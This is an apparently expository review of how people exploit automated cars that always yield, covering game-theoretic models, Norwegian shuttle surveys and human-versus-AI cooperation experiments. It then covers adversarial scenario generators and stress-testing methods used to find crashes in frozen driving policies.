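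With a human driver there are several equilibria, as in Chicken. In two of them, either the cyclist or the driver goes and the other yields. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which the cyclist rides about 6% of the time and the driver goes about 3% of the time. Multiplying the two gives a collision in about one encounter in 590. When Michieli and Badia simulated a million encounters, collisions became rarer as the share of automated cars rose. This result follows almost directly from their assumption that automated cars always stop and so never hit anyone.

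Stopping is dominant largely because the car gets a payoff of 10 for stopping in front of a cyclist who is already waiting. Nobody is crossing in that case, so stopping only leaves both sides waiting. A manufacturer could lower this payoff without reducing the penalty for a collision. Stopping would then no longer be dominant, and the car would do better by driving on whenever it predicted that the cyclist would wait.

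Michieli and Badia also tried a law that fines people 15 for crossing out of turn. In the new game's only equilibrium, the cyclist yields and the car goes. They present this as support for the fine, but they also changed other payoffs. The fine alone would reduce the payoff for cycling in front of a stopping car from 20 to 5, which is still more than the original 3 for yielding. The cyclist yields because they also raised the payoff for yielding to 15. The car goes because they lowered its payoff for a needless stop from 10 to 4 and raised its payoff for driving past a waiting cyclist to 10. With the original payoffs, a fine above 17 would make the cyclist wait, but the car would stop as well.

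In their second model, whether a pedestrian can make a car yield depends heavily on braking distance. The pedestrian decides whether to cross a lane 3.75 m wide, which takes about 2.7 seconds, and the car then brakes at 2.5 m/s² or keeps going. If the car is travelling at 30 km/h and is more than 22 m away, the pedestrian gets across before it arrives. If it is between 13 m and 22 m away, the pedestrian can cross only if the car brakes, and an automated car that reacts at once will brake in time. A human driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react can brake in time only from about 21 m or more. At this speed, the stretch of road in which a pedestrian can force the car to brake is therefore about 9 m long for the automated car, compared with about 2 m for the human driver.

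In Michieli and Badia's simulation, pedestrians crossed more often in front of automated cars than in front of human drivers. Part of this difference comes from speed, because they set the average speed at 30 km/h for automated cars and 50 km/h for human drivers.

### Automated shuttles in two Norwegian towns

Bjørnskau, Aasvik and colleagues (2023), in *"Game over" for autonomous shuttles in mixed traffic?*, tested the prediction on real streets. They expected people to be careful at first, but to start going first after two or three months, once they had learned that the shuttles always stopped. They also thought people might later become considerate again, because a vehicle that always gives way can seem weak and people may have a norm against bullying the weak.

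Researchers interviewed pedestrians and cyclists along two shuttle routes, once before the shuttles started and three times afterwards. They interviewed 516 people in Kongsberg, a town of about 22,000, between September 2018 and September 2019, and 549 in Oslo between April and September 2019. The shuttles were small buses with a safety steward on board and a top speed of 16 to 18 km/h. Only people who met a shuttle more than once a month answered the questions about how they behaved towards it.

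The clearest support for the prediction came from cyclists in Oslo. On a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always), their average rating of how often they yielded to the shuttle fell from 6.65 in June to 4.31 in September. The share who said they never yielded rose from 3% to 30%. They also agreed more with the statement that they often crossed first because they knew the shuttle would stop, although their average agreement in September was only 3.41 out of 7.

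Pedestrians in Kongsberg did not change in this way. Most said that they yielded, and in one of three crossing situations they reported yielding more often in September than in June. Cyclists in Kongsberg tended to report yielding less over time, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Too few pedestrians responded in Oslo to compare the months.

The Oslo result is weaker than the jump from 3% to 30% suggests. Only 32 cyclists answered in June, so 3% is one person. Bjørnskau and colleagues interviewed whoever was on the street each time, so the September group may have differed from the June group in other ways. They asked many questions and found a significant change on only a few. The answers are also all self-reported. In Kongsberg, which hopes to become a technology hub, some respondents told an interviewer that it was not acceptable to be negative about such trials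 there.

The surveys did not fully test the argument either, because between 15% and 25% of respondents said they were unsure that the shuttle would stop, and this share did not fall with time. They had some reason for doubt, since video showed that the Oslo shuttles in many cases failed to yield when the traffic rules required it. By the calculation above, even much less doubt would make waiting sensible. Bjørnskau and colleagues cite an experiment by Şahin and co-workers in which people told that automated vehicles would always yield tended to yield less themselves.

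Other explanations concern the people and the streets. Commuters in Oslo had more chance to learn how the shuttle behaved, because it ran during rush hour there, while in Kongsberg it ran only from 10 a.m. to 2 p.m. A pedestrian in a small town is also easier to recognise than a passing cyclist in a city, so they have more reason to be polite. On a pedestrian street, stepping aside takes almost no effort, so people may not care who goes first.

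Cyclists in Oslo wanted to get past the shuttle, which was often slower than they were, and usually overtook it when riding behind it. Bjørnskau and colleagues note that road users who overtake these shuttles often cut in too closely, which makes the shuttle brake abruptly. Road users may do this just to get past a slow vehicle, without meaning to test the shuttle's rule.

### Do people exploit a cooperative machine?

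Street surveys can't easily separate trust in a machine from willingness to take advantage of it. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) separated the two with online games played for small amounts of money. They told each participant whether the partner was a person or an AI agent, and asked what the participant expected the partner to do.

In the Trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points for each side or let the second player decide. The second player can then give both sides 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first with nothing. By then the second player knows that the first has cooperated, much like a pedestrian who sees that a car has begun to brake. When the partner was a person, 75% of second players chose 70 points each, compared with 34% when the partner was an AI agent. They had expected about the same cooperation from people (79%)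 and AI agents (83%), so distrust doesn't explain the difference.

The researchers' version of Chicken resembles a crossing more closely, because both players choose at once. If both cooperate, each gets 70 points. If only one cooperates, that player gets 20 and the other gets 100. If neither does, both get nothing. In this game, 69% of people cooperated with a person and 56% with an AI agent. The agents cooperated at the same rate as people, so a player could expect about 69 points for refusing to cooperate and about 55 for cooperating. A purely selfish player would therefore have refused with either partner. More people refused with the AI agent than with a person, but more than half still gave up money to cooperate with it.

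Karpus and colleagues ran the Trust and Chicken games again with different descriptions of the AI agent. The result held in Trust but was weaker in Chicken, which they attributed partly to people being more cautious during the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants who learned that the agent was earning money for an institution still exploited it in Trust. This matters for robotaxis, which earn money for a company, although people might respond differently to a car with a passenger visibly waiting inside.

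In another game, Stag Hunt, a player who lets down a cooperative partner scores more than the partner but less than by cooperating. People cooperated with AI agents in this game about as often as with humans, so they did not simply want to beat the machine. In a game about returning a favour, 43% of players returned it to a person and 22% to an AI agent, and those who took advantage of the agent felt less guilty about it.

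These experiments differ from real traffic in several ways. Refusing to cooperate in Chicken could gain a participant 60 cents and could not injure anyone. Each person played only once, so no one developed a reputation or learned a partner's habits. The AI agents were also no more reliable than people, whereas Millard-Ball's argument is about a car that never fails to yield. The games show that some people feel freer to take advantage of a machine, but they don't measure what share of pedestrians would step out in front of a self-driving car.

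The effect may also vary between countries. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues had 600 people in Japan play the Trust game or the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if neither defects than if both do. They compared the results with the earlier American data.

| Share who cooperated | With a person | With an AI agent |
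|---|---|---|
| **Trust, second player, United States** | 75% | 34% |
| **Trust, second player, Japan** | 66% | 56% |
| **Prisoner's Dilemma, United States** | 49% | 36% |
| **Prisoner's Dilemma, Japan** | 41% | 42% |

The researchers report that people in Japan do not exploit machines. There is good evidence that the effect is smaller there, at least in the Trust game, but the ten-point gap between people and AI agents in that game could be a real difference that the sample was too small to confirm. An earlier study, *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion* (de Melo and Terada, 2019), reported that participants from Japan and the United States cooperated less with machines, and that the ethnicity of the machine's virtual face could mitigate this.

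Guilt may account for part of the national difference. According to LMU, the Munich university where Karpus works, people in Japan felt as guilty about exploiting a machine as about exploiting a person. LMU also reports Karpus's conjecture that driverless taxis might take off in Tokyo long before they do in Berlin, London or New York. Nobody has yet tested this by comparing how pedestrians in those cities treat the same car.

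People's willingness to cooperate with a machine also depends on how it behaves. *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,152 participants in which AI agents designed to be fair drew as much cooperation as human partners did, while purely cooperative agents did not. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 126 people played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a chatbot they could talk to, and cooperation was high and at first comparable to that between humans. A partner in a repeated game can refuse to cooperate after being cheated, but a car can't drive at a pedestrian who stepped in front of it last time, and it will rarely meet the same pedestrian again soon enough for a milder response to matter.

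### Taking priority, obstruction and attack

People may make an automated car stop for quite different reasons. Somebody taking priority only wants to cross first. The delay is usually a few seconds, as in the Chicken table, and a fine, a fence or a long wait at the kerb could change the person's choice.

Someone obstructing the car wants to keep it in place, so they gain more the longer it is delayed, whereas the pedestrian in the Chicken table gains by getting out of the way quickly. In July 2023, activists in San Francisco protested against driverless taxis operated by Waymo and Cruise by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, which immobilised them. Others may obstruct a car as a prank or to harass a passenger. A car that will never drive into a person cannot end the obstruction by being more assertive. It needs another way out, such as reversing or changing its route, or help from a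 remote operator or the police.

An attacker wants to damage the car or hurt the people in it. In February 2024, a crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown smashed the windows of an empty Waymo car and set it on fire. A car that stops for people in its path is easier to attack, but the stopping rule is not the attacker's motive. The main remedies are policing and a safe way for the car to leave.

Incidents like these show that people obstruct and attack these cars, but not how often. The Norwegian surveys asked about yielding and overtaking and did not count deliberate blockades. A useful figure would be how often pedestrians deliberately stop a car per thousand encounters, alongside the same figure for human-driven taxis. Researchers would have to distinguish a person who is blocking the car from one who is waiting for a friend or hasn't noticed it, which is hard to judge from video.

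Waymo has made its cars drive more assertively since 2025. This can reduce delays in which a car waits for somebody who is standing near the road but does not intend to cross. It helps much less when a person is in front of the car, as long as the car still stops for them. A more assertive car might also restore some of the doubt that makes pedestrians wait, but only if they believe it could fail to stop, and they would learn from experience that a safe car does stop.

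### Cameras, law and the case for letting pedestrians win

Automated cars carry cameras, which may record the face of anyone who blocks the car. This is a reason to expect less abuse than a model with anonymous players predicts, and it fits the suggestion that people in Kongsberg were polite because others could recognise them. But a recording deters only people who have something to fear from it, so it may discourage vandalism without giving someone who is crossing legally any reason to wait.

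The law could provide such a reason where crossing is illegal. Millard-Ball discusses enforcement against jaywalking, and the fine in the cyclist model works the same way if it is large enough and people expect to pay it. At a marked crossing, however, pedestrians often already have the right of way. If automated cars lead people to use this right when fear of human drivers had stopped them before, the cars will be slower, but the pedestrians will not be exploiting them objectionably.

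People who could safely go first may also hold back because of social norms. Clear majorities in both Norwegian towns agreed that people should give way to the shuttle and not force it to stop. This was true even of the Oslo cyclists whose reported yielding had fallen, so agreement with a norm is weak evidence of what people will do when they are in a hurry.

Whether this needs a remedy depends on whose time counts. In the Chicken table, a car that always yields merely transfers time to a pedestrian who goes first. When a shuttle with six passengers yields to one pedestrian, the passengers lose twelve seconds in total and the pedestrian saves two. The totals are reversed when a car with one occupant yields to six people crossing together. Millard-Ball regards slower cars as a trade for streets that are more pleasant to walk in, and suggests that planners could use the change to create more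 such streets.

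## Finding the best response to a fixed driving policy

A scenario generator can run a car through a simulation many thousands of times and search for the behaviour that works best against it. This search is simpler than a two-player game because the car's policy is fixed, so the generator can treat it as part of the environment.

### The frozen policy as part of the environment

In a stochastic game, let $T(s' \mid s,a,b)$ be the probability of reaching state $s'$ from state $s$ when the ego vehicle takes action $a$ and the adversary takes action $b$, and let $\pi(a \mid s)$ be the probability that the ego policy chooses $a$ in state $s$. Once engineers freeze $\pi$, the adversary faces the transition probabilities

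$$T_\pi(s' \mid s,b) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,T(s' \mid s,a,b).$$

With $\pi$ fixed, the ego vehicle's behaviour helps determine what follows the adversary's action $b$, just as road friction does. Both the transition probabilities and the adversary's reward are averaged over the ego vehicle's actions. The result is an ordinary Markov decision process in which the adversary is the only decision maker, and an optimal policy in it is a best response to $\pi$.

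If the ego policy is deterministic, the sum has a single term, $T(s' \mid s,\pi(s),b)$, but the formula works for any frozen policy. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) used it against stochastic policies. They argue that a fixed opponent is realistic because developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then freeze it, so that retraining cannot introduce new problems. Because the fixed ego policy leaves the adversary as the only decision maker, the adversary never needs to randomize, even if the ego vehicle does. Any memory the ego policy uses becomes part of the state.

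The reward determines what kind of adversary the search produces. A reward for saving time and staying safe produces a self-interested road user, while a bonus for crashes produces the kind of opponent a scenario generator needs. Neither search needs the ego policy's formula. In reinforcement learning, software improves its choices by trial and error, so the adversary only has to act and observe the result, which testers call black-box access.

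If the driving policy and the simulator are both deterministic and every run starts from the same state, the adversary can predict each of the ego vehicle's reactions. A fixed list of steering and braking commands then works as well as a strategy that watches the ego vehicle and adapts. A tester can record a list that causes a crash and replay it to reproduce the same crash every time.

Against a stochastic policy, the recording works only some of the time. If it causes a crash only when the ego vehicle accelerates at three successive moments, and the vehicle does so with probability 0.6 each time, the recording succeeds in 0.6³, or about 22%, of runs. An adversary that can easily try again needs four or five attempts on average. One that watches the ego vehicle and adapts to unexpected moves may need fewer. Testers can make a stochastic policy repeatable by fixing its random seed, which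 other road users have no way to do.

### Adaptive stress testing

Almost any car will crash if the other road users are reckless enough. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the ego vehicle's lane at the last moment. Their method therefore looks for the most likely failure rather than just any failure. They used it to test prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system, and other researchers have applied it to cars.

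The tester first supplies a probability model $p(x_t \mid s_t)$ of the disturbances $x_t$, which may be gusts of wind, sensor errors or the movements of a pedestrian. The search then tries to solve

$$\max_{x_0,x_1,\dots}\ \prod_t p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to the last state lying in } E,$$

where $E$ is the set of states that count as a failure. Reinforcement learning maximises a sum, so the adversary receives $\log p(x_t \mid s_t)$ at each step, and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. It also receives a bonus if the run ends in a failure. If the run does not, it pays a penalty equal to the miss distance, for example how far the car was from the pedestrian. The solution is a best response for an adversary who wants a crash but has to pay for every unusual move.

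The method needs little access to the ego policy. In one version, the search has no access to the simulator's state. It chooses seeds for the random number generator, and after each step it receives only the likelihood of that step, whether a failure has occurred and the miss distance. It returns the seeds that led to the most likely failure it found, which engineers can use to replay that failure exactly. If a stochastic ego policy draws its actions from the same generator, the search controls those draws too. It may then report a crash that depends on unlucky draws by the ego policy, which no other road user could have controlled.

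In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) tested a car driven by a modified Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) as it approached a pedestrian crossing at about 11 m/s. The car treated the nearest pedestrian in the road as a vehicle to stop behind, but ignored anyone still off the road. The search controlled the pedestrians' accelerations and the errors in the car's sensors, and it found collisions from all three starting arrangements. In one, a pedestrian who started a few steps back from the road behaved almost normally, walking straight on and entering the road when the car had very little time to respond. Koren and colleagues blamed the car for this collision and suggested that it should monitor the area beyond the kerb. They blamed the pedestrian for the other two.

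They ran the search in two ways. One used Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible sequences of events and concentrates on the promising ones. The other used a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. They report that the network needed less than 1% as many simulation steps as tree search. This is true of two arrangements, where the network used 0.8 million and 1 million steps and tree search used 491 million and 1.61 billion. In the arrangement where the car was to blame, the network used 0.8 million steps and tree search used 1.85 million, so the network needed 43% as many. Each tree-search figure is the average for one run multiplied by 100, so a single run found that collision in about 18,500 steps. The network's clearer advantage is that it found a more likely collision than tree search in every arrangement.

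The network also needed more information than the tree search, because it took the relative positions and speeds of the car and the pedestrians as inputs. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2019) lists this among the network's drawbacks, along with the need for a new search from each starting position.

Sometimes the search finds no crash. Rewarding likely behaviour discourages the unusual moves that a crash may require, so the adversary may learn to behave normally. The miss distance is meant to prevent this, but testers do not always have a good measure of how close a run came to failure. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, left out the miss distance in a simulated pedestrian crossing. The exploration algorithm Go-Explore still found crashes, including in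 scenarios that other reinforcement learning methods could not solve. Even when the search succeeds, it tends to return unavoidable crashes and to find the same types again, as Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*. They obtained a more varied set by building knowledge of driving into the search.

### Learning an adversarial driver

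Reinforcement learning can also produce an adversarial policy that observes and reacts to traffic. Testers can start such an adversary from many positions, and it can adjust to an ego vehicle whose moves vary.

Gleave and colleagues trained adversarial policies for simulated robots, including a blocker that tries to stop a runner from reaching a line. The policies they attacked had practised against earlier versions of their opponents for at least 680 million time steps, while the adversaries trained for 20 million. One adversarial blocker won 86% of its games, compared with 47% for an ordinary blocker. It never stood up, but lay on the ground in contorted positions that led the runner's policy to choose bad actions. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of the games. Blockers that lay still or moved at random won less than 1%, so looking strange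 was not enough to beat the runner.

People can also find such weaknesses. In a fighting game studied in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), human players could beat trained policies fairly consistently by defending and kicking low at the right moment.

Gleave and colleagues studied only zero-sum games because even an optimal policy may be exploitable in a partly cooperative activity such as driving. For example, a car that always yields may be following an optimal policy that other drivers can exploit.

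Sharif and Marijan (2021), in *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness of Multi-agent Autonomous Driving*, applied the same reduction to cars. Two ego vehicles learned to cross a T-junction from camera images in the urban driving simulator CARLA. The researchers then froze both policies and trained a third car against one of them, using about a fifth as many training steps. They tried two reward functions for the third car. Both rewarded progress, speed and driving off the road, and one added a large bonus for collisions. The table gives the average error rate over 50 test episodes on a scale from 0 to 1, with the first ego vehicle's rate before the second's.

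| Error | No adversary | Adversary with collision bonus | Adversary without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hitting cars** | 0 / 0 | 0.19 / 0.10 | 0.55 / 0.40 |
| **Hitting other objects** | 0.02 / 0.04 | 0 / 0.15 | 0.65 / 0.28 |
| **Driving off the road** | 0.09 / 0.28 | 0.16 / 0.38 | 0.91 / 0.97 |

The adversary without the collision bonus did far more damage, including to the ego vehicle it had not trained against. Early stopping after crashes may have hidden some of the collision-seeking adversary's effect on collisions with objects, but the first collisions came sooner without the bonus, after about 14 seconds instead of 28 to 60. The collision-seeking adversary was evidently far from a best response, because a different policy controlling the same car caused more collisions. Sharif and Marijan compared these results with driving without an adversary, rather than with an ordinary car in its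 place, so some of the damage may have come from the extra traffic.

*Sharpening the Spear* (2025) explains that an adversary is difficult to train because the moments when an attack can succeed are rare and depend on the situation. An adversary that attacks all the time is inefficient, while one that may attack only occasionally explores too little, and its training often becomes unstable. The paper addresses this by guiding the adversary with a policy that imitates successful attacks.

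### Altering recorded traffic

A tester can also start from a recording of real traffic and change the path of one vehicle until the ego vehicle fails. An optimiser shifts the path slightly, replays the scene with the ego policy controlling the ego vehicle, and keeps the changes that bring the two vehicles closer to a collision. Limits on acceleration and on deviation from the original path keep the motion plausible.

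If the tester has access to the ego policy's internals and a suitable simulator, the optimiser can calculate how each small shift affects the outcome. With only black-box access, it has to try many variants. In both cases it returns one altered scene, which a deterministic ego vehicle will fail on every replay. The search can get stuck near the original recording and miss failures that need a very different manoeuvre. The altered path is also fixed, so it may no longer cause a crash if the ego vehicle acts at random or its software changes slightly.

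Some newer generators choose the other vehicles' movements while the ego vehicle reacts. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) does this with a diffusion model, a neural network that here turns random noise into realistic traffic. The method steers the model towards failures and treats the ego policy as a black box. At the same strength of attack, an IDM car and a rule-based planner each failed in 51.43% of tests, though their collisions were of different kinds. A partly learned policy called BITS failed in 25.71%, but its failures were more severe. These percentages match 18 and 9 failures in 35 scenes, so the sample may be small.

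### STARS and a reward that considers blame

Engineers learn little about a policy from crashes the policy could not have prevented. *Multi-Agent Vulnerability Discovery for Autonomous Driving with Hazard Arbitration Reward* (Liu, Mu and colleagues, 2021) introduces a reward that steers the search away from such crashes. Its framework, STARS, trains one or more attacking cars against a fixed ego policy, among other cars that drive normally. The attackers share a policy and a reward, so they act as a team and the reduction to one decision problem still applies.

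The attackers receive +10 when the ego vehicle collides with any car and −10.5 for an aggressive action, which means a lane change or an acceleration above a set limit. A small additional reward based on distance speeds up training. Apart from that reward, an attacker that causes a crash with a single lane change gets 10 − 10.5 = −0.5, which is worse than the 0 it would get by doing neither. It can get a positive total only by keeping its lane and changing speed gently until the ego vehicle makes a mistake. The penalty is a rough measure of blame, since it also applies to a lane change made with plenty of room.

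Liu and colleagues tested four ego policies in three road settings: a four-lane one-way highway, a two-lane road with a third lane merging into it, and a two-lane roundabout. The first policy, value iteration, divides traffic into a finite set of states and calculates the best action for each. The second, robust value iteration, also allows for errors in the transition probabilities. The other two, D3QN and PPO, are neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. D3QN estimates the value of each action and normally takes the highest-valued one, while PPO learns a probability for each action. The table shows how often the attackers succeeded.

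| Setting | Value iteration | Robust value iteration | D3QN | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Highway, 1 attacker** | 47.9% | 47.1% | 13.6% | 1.9% |
| **Highway, 2 attackers** | 76.1% | 74.6% | 27.8% | 2.3% |
| **Highway, 3 attackers** | 72.8% | 85.5% | 58.2% | 3.7% |
| **Merge, 1 attacker** | 20.2% | 32.3% | 6.8% | 0% |
| **Merge, 2 attackers** | 77.2% | 81.4% | 13.0% | 3.2% |
| **Merge, 3 attackers** | 88.0% | 90.3% | 31.0% | 4.2% |
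| **Roundabout, 1 attacker** | 12.6% | 13.1% | 8.6% | 1.6% |
| **Roundabout, 2 attackers** | 19.8% | 27.8% | 7.3% | 9.7% |
| **Roundabout, 3 attackers** | 25.6% | 27.0% | 20.8% | 11.3% |

Against the two value-iteration policies, an attacker often only had to drive close by in the next lane. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the finite set of states, which makes many of the policies' lane changes risky. Robust value iteration did worse than ordinary value iteration in seven of the nine rows. Both methods use the same kind of simplified model, and allowing for errors in its probabilities presumably does not help when the states are too coarse.

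D3QN's failures took more coordination between the attackers. On the highway, one attacker drove in front of it and another beside it, until it tried to overtake between them and crashed. At the merge, one attacker stayed ahead of it on the main road while another joined from the merging lane. D3QN then changed lanes and hit a third vehicle slightly behind it in the next lane.

### Are stochastic policies harder to attack?

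PPO had the lowest failure rate in eight of the nine rows, and it is the only one of the four methods that learns a stochastic policy. Randomness may not be why it was safer, because the policies also differ in their models and training. Value iteration and D3QN are both deterministic in normal use, yet with one attacker on the highway their failure rates differ by 34 percentage points, compared with only 12 between D3QN and PPO. D3QN and PPO had the same inputs and actions but different training algorithms. Liu and colleagues also do not state whether PPO drew its actions at random during the tests or always took the most probable one, which would have made all four policies deterministic.

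Badly chosen randomness can make a policy much easier to exploit. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) gives the exact losses of three simple poker strategies against a best response, added over both seats at a two-player table. A player who always folds loses 1.50 big blinds (the big blind is a compulsory bet), one who always calls loses 2.33, and one who chooses every action at random loses 8.80.

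A fair test of the effect of randomness would run one trained driving policy twice, once drawing its actions from the learned probabilities and once always taking the most probable action, and train a new adversary against each version. No driving study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) compares several methods, including TD3, which produces a deterministic policy. Small disturbances changed TD3's actions less than those of the other existing methods, which the paper attributes to TD3's determinism, but TD3 still did poorly against a trained adversary. The policies came from different algorithms, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of randomness.

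The closest comparison comes from the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players write down their moves and reveal them together. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) varied the temperature of trained networks, which controls how randomly they choose moves. At temperature $t$, a move with learned probability $p$ is played with probability proportional to $p^{1/t}$. The network uses its learned probabilities at $t=1$ and almost always makes its most probable move when $t$ is near 0. At $t=0.5$, an 80% to 20% split between two moves becomes about 94% to 6%.

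The networks were least exploitable at a temperature of 0.5. According to the paper, lower temperatures give better moves, but the player still needs some mixing to be hard to exploit. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) also found 0.5 to be the least exploitable temperature for its basic policy. Even so, an opponent trained against that policy scored at least 54%, compared with 14.3% for an equal share among seven players. Unlike Diplomacy players, drivers can often see and respond to each other's moves, so the best temperature for a driving policy may well be close to 0.

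### Why a failed search proves little

Exploitability is the gap between the value a policy could have guaranteed, $v^*$, and what it gets against a best response. Let $V(\pi,b)$ be the ego vehicle's expected payoff against adversary $b$, and let $\hat b$ be the best adversary that a search has found. Since $\hat b$ can't hurt the ego vehicle more than the true best response does,

$$v^* - V(\pi,\hat b) \;\le\; v^* - \min_b V(\pi,b).$$

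The right-hand side is the exploitability, and the search measures only the left-hand side. A small measured value may mean that the policy is robust or that the search was poor. Driving studies usually report a crash rate instead, but the same reasoning applies because the crash rate under one adversary cannot exceed the highest rate under any permitted adversary. *Beyond Local Nash Equilibria for Adversarial Networks* (2018) suggests reading a failed attack as "robust up to our computational resources to attack it".

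The poker strategies show how large the error can be, because their exact losses are known. Timbers and colleagues compared a learned adversary with a search method designed for poker. Against the player who always calls, the learned adversary found 69% of the possible gain, while the poker method found 99%. Against the random player, the learned adversary found 99% and the poker method 65%.

The STARS results also suggest that the search sometimes missed the best response. The success rate against D3QN on the roundabout fell from 8.6% with one attacker to 7.3% with two, and the rate against value iteration on the highway fell from 76.1% with two attackers to 72.8% with three. An extra attacker could have driven much like the ordinary car it replaced, so a best response should not get noticeably worse. Unless these drops are due to chance, the search was harder to solve with more attackers.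 The 0% success rate against PPO at the merge shows only that this lone attacker failed. Two attackers caused crashes there in 3.2% of runs.

Testing with a single type of attack can also rank policies incorrectly. *STA* (2026) attacks the ego vehicle's observations, for example by delaying camera images, instead of controlling other cars. Under this attack, a PPO policy collided in more runs than a policy called DARRL (35.6% vs. 18.6%), but under a rival attack called ADV, PPO collided in fewer (16.8% vs. 32.2%).

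*Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026), which is about scoring researchers, proposes four checks that would also work for driving. They help show whether a search failed to find a strong attack because the rule is robust or because the search was poor. The search must rediscover known flaws, which in driving could include the IDM car's failure to detect people on the kerb. It must have the same computing budget against every policy. Testers should also search a fine grid around the best attack found, varying two influential settings at a time. Finally, they should try each attack on every other policy, because an attack developed against one may work better on another.

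A policy that passes all four checks may still fail against attacks that testers didn't try. Setting an upper limit on its exploitability requires an argument that covers every behaviour open to the adversary. Lee and colleagues note that formal verification, which checks a mathematical model exhaustively or proves properties of it, can rule out failures in that model. It scales poorly to large systems, so users often have to simplify the model or verify only parts of the system.

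## What an adversarial test result does and does not show

A crash caused by a scenario generator shows that the crash is possible in the simulator, but the ego policy may not be to blame. In the pedestrian-crossing tests described above, Koren and colleagues blamed the car for only one of the three collisions they found. Before engineers change a policy because of such a crash, they need to know whether any driver could have avoided it, who was responsible, whether people drive the way the adversary did, and whether the vehicles could react to each other.

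### Could any driver have avoided it?

The method in *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (2021) runs a second search after each crash. It keeps the other vehicles close to the paths that caused the crash and looks for a safe path for the ego vehicle. If it finds none, for example because several cars squeeze the ego vehicle at once, it discards the scenario. The second search uses the other vehicles' future paths, so some of the crashes it keeps were avoidable only by a driver who knew those paths in advance. It may also discard avoidable crashes, because the search can miss a safe path.

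*ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses physics instead to test whether a crash is avoidable. The goal is to generate scenarios in which a car could physically avoid crashing but the tested policy crashes. The generator computes two scores at every moment. The first estimates how close the ego vehicle is to a crash. The second uses the vehicles' positions, speeds and maximum accelerations to calculate whether braking and steering could still prevent one. While the second score is high enough, the adversary learns to increase the risk. When that score falls below a threshold, or is about to, training rewards the adversary for making the crash avoidable again.

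Suppose the ego vehicle follows another car at speed $v_r$, the car in front travels at $v_f$, and their maximum decelerations are $a_r$ and $a_f$. If both brake fully at the same moment, comparing their stopping distances gives the gap they need:

$$d_{\text{stop}} = \frac{v_r^2}{2a_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_f}.$$

With speeds of 20 and 10 m/s and decelerations of 8 and 6 m/s², this is 25 − 8.3 = 16.7 m. ScenePilot takes the larger of this distance and $(v_r-v_f)^2/2(a_r-a_f)$, the gap needed to avoid contact before the two speeds become equal. The second distance is 25 m here, but it does not apply because the car in front stops after 1.7 seconds and the speeds would become equal only after 5. Using the formula here amounts to assuming that the front car reverses after stopping. A gap of 20 m is enough for both cars to stop safely, but ScenePilot classifies it as too short for braking alone.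 This error makes the generator avoid some scenes that the ego vehicle could have survived, but it does not lead to unfair blame.

Other assumptions can lead to unfair blame. The calculation allows no reaction time, though a car at 20 m/s travels 10 m in half a second. It also considers only the ego vehicle and the adversary, so it may treat a crash as avoidable when the only escape is into a lane that another car occupies. ScenePilot classes a crash as avoidable if a perfect driver might have avoided it, which is a higher standard than careful human driving.

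Ruan and colleagues tested three trained policies in eight kinds of traffic situation on SafeBench, a test platform built on the CARLA simulator. The policies crashed in 89.3% of ScenePilot's scenarios, compared with 83.1% for ChatScene, the most effective earlier generator. ScenePilot's runs also had a smaller share of moments before the crash when avoiding it was physically impossible. Because ScenePilot keeps the scenes that worked best against a stand-in policy, these percentages don't measure how often the policies would crash in ordinary traffic.

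The tested policies also received only four numbers as input: the distance to the next waypoint, the car's speed, its rate of turning, and whether there was a vehicle in front. A policy with this input cannot tell that a car is approaching from the side. A crash can therefore be physically avoidable even though no policy limited to this input could avoid it. In that case, engineers should improve the input before they change the driving rule.

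Ruan and colleagues generated 100 left turns across oncoming traffic against CARLA's built-in Autopilot and replayed them with other systems. The better-equipped systems crashed much less often than the three policies with four inputs. Autopilot crashed in 11% of the turns and TransFuser, which plans from raw sensor data, in 16%, compared with 57% for TD3, 79% for SAC and 88% for PPO. PPO crashed most often, although it had been the hardest policy to attack in most of the STARS experiments.

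### Who was responsible?

STARS penalises attackers for aggressive moves, but it does not identify which of several vehicles caused a crash. *KG-ASG* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) chooses in advance which vehicle will cause the conflict. A language model trained on descriptions of crash types examines a recorded traffic scene and chooses a type of conflict, such as a cut-in or crossing conflict. It then picks one vehicle to cause the conflict and up to two others to support it. The supporting vehicles may block the ego vehicle's escape routes but must not touch it. Another program chooses the paths, and filters are meant to reject any that leave the road, break traffic signals or require implausible motion.

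The crash rate alone would not show the benefit of these restrictions. An earlier version of KG-ASG caused a crash in 92.8% of scenes and the full version in 92.6%. But the share of scenes in which only the chosen vehicle hit the ego vehicle, and no one left the road or disobeyed a signal, rose from 68.8% to 92.2%.

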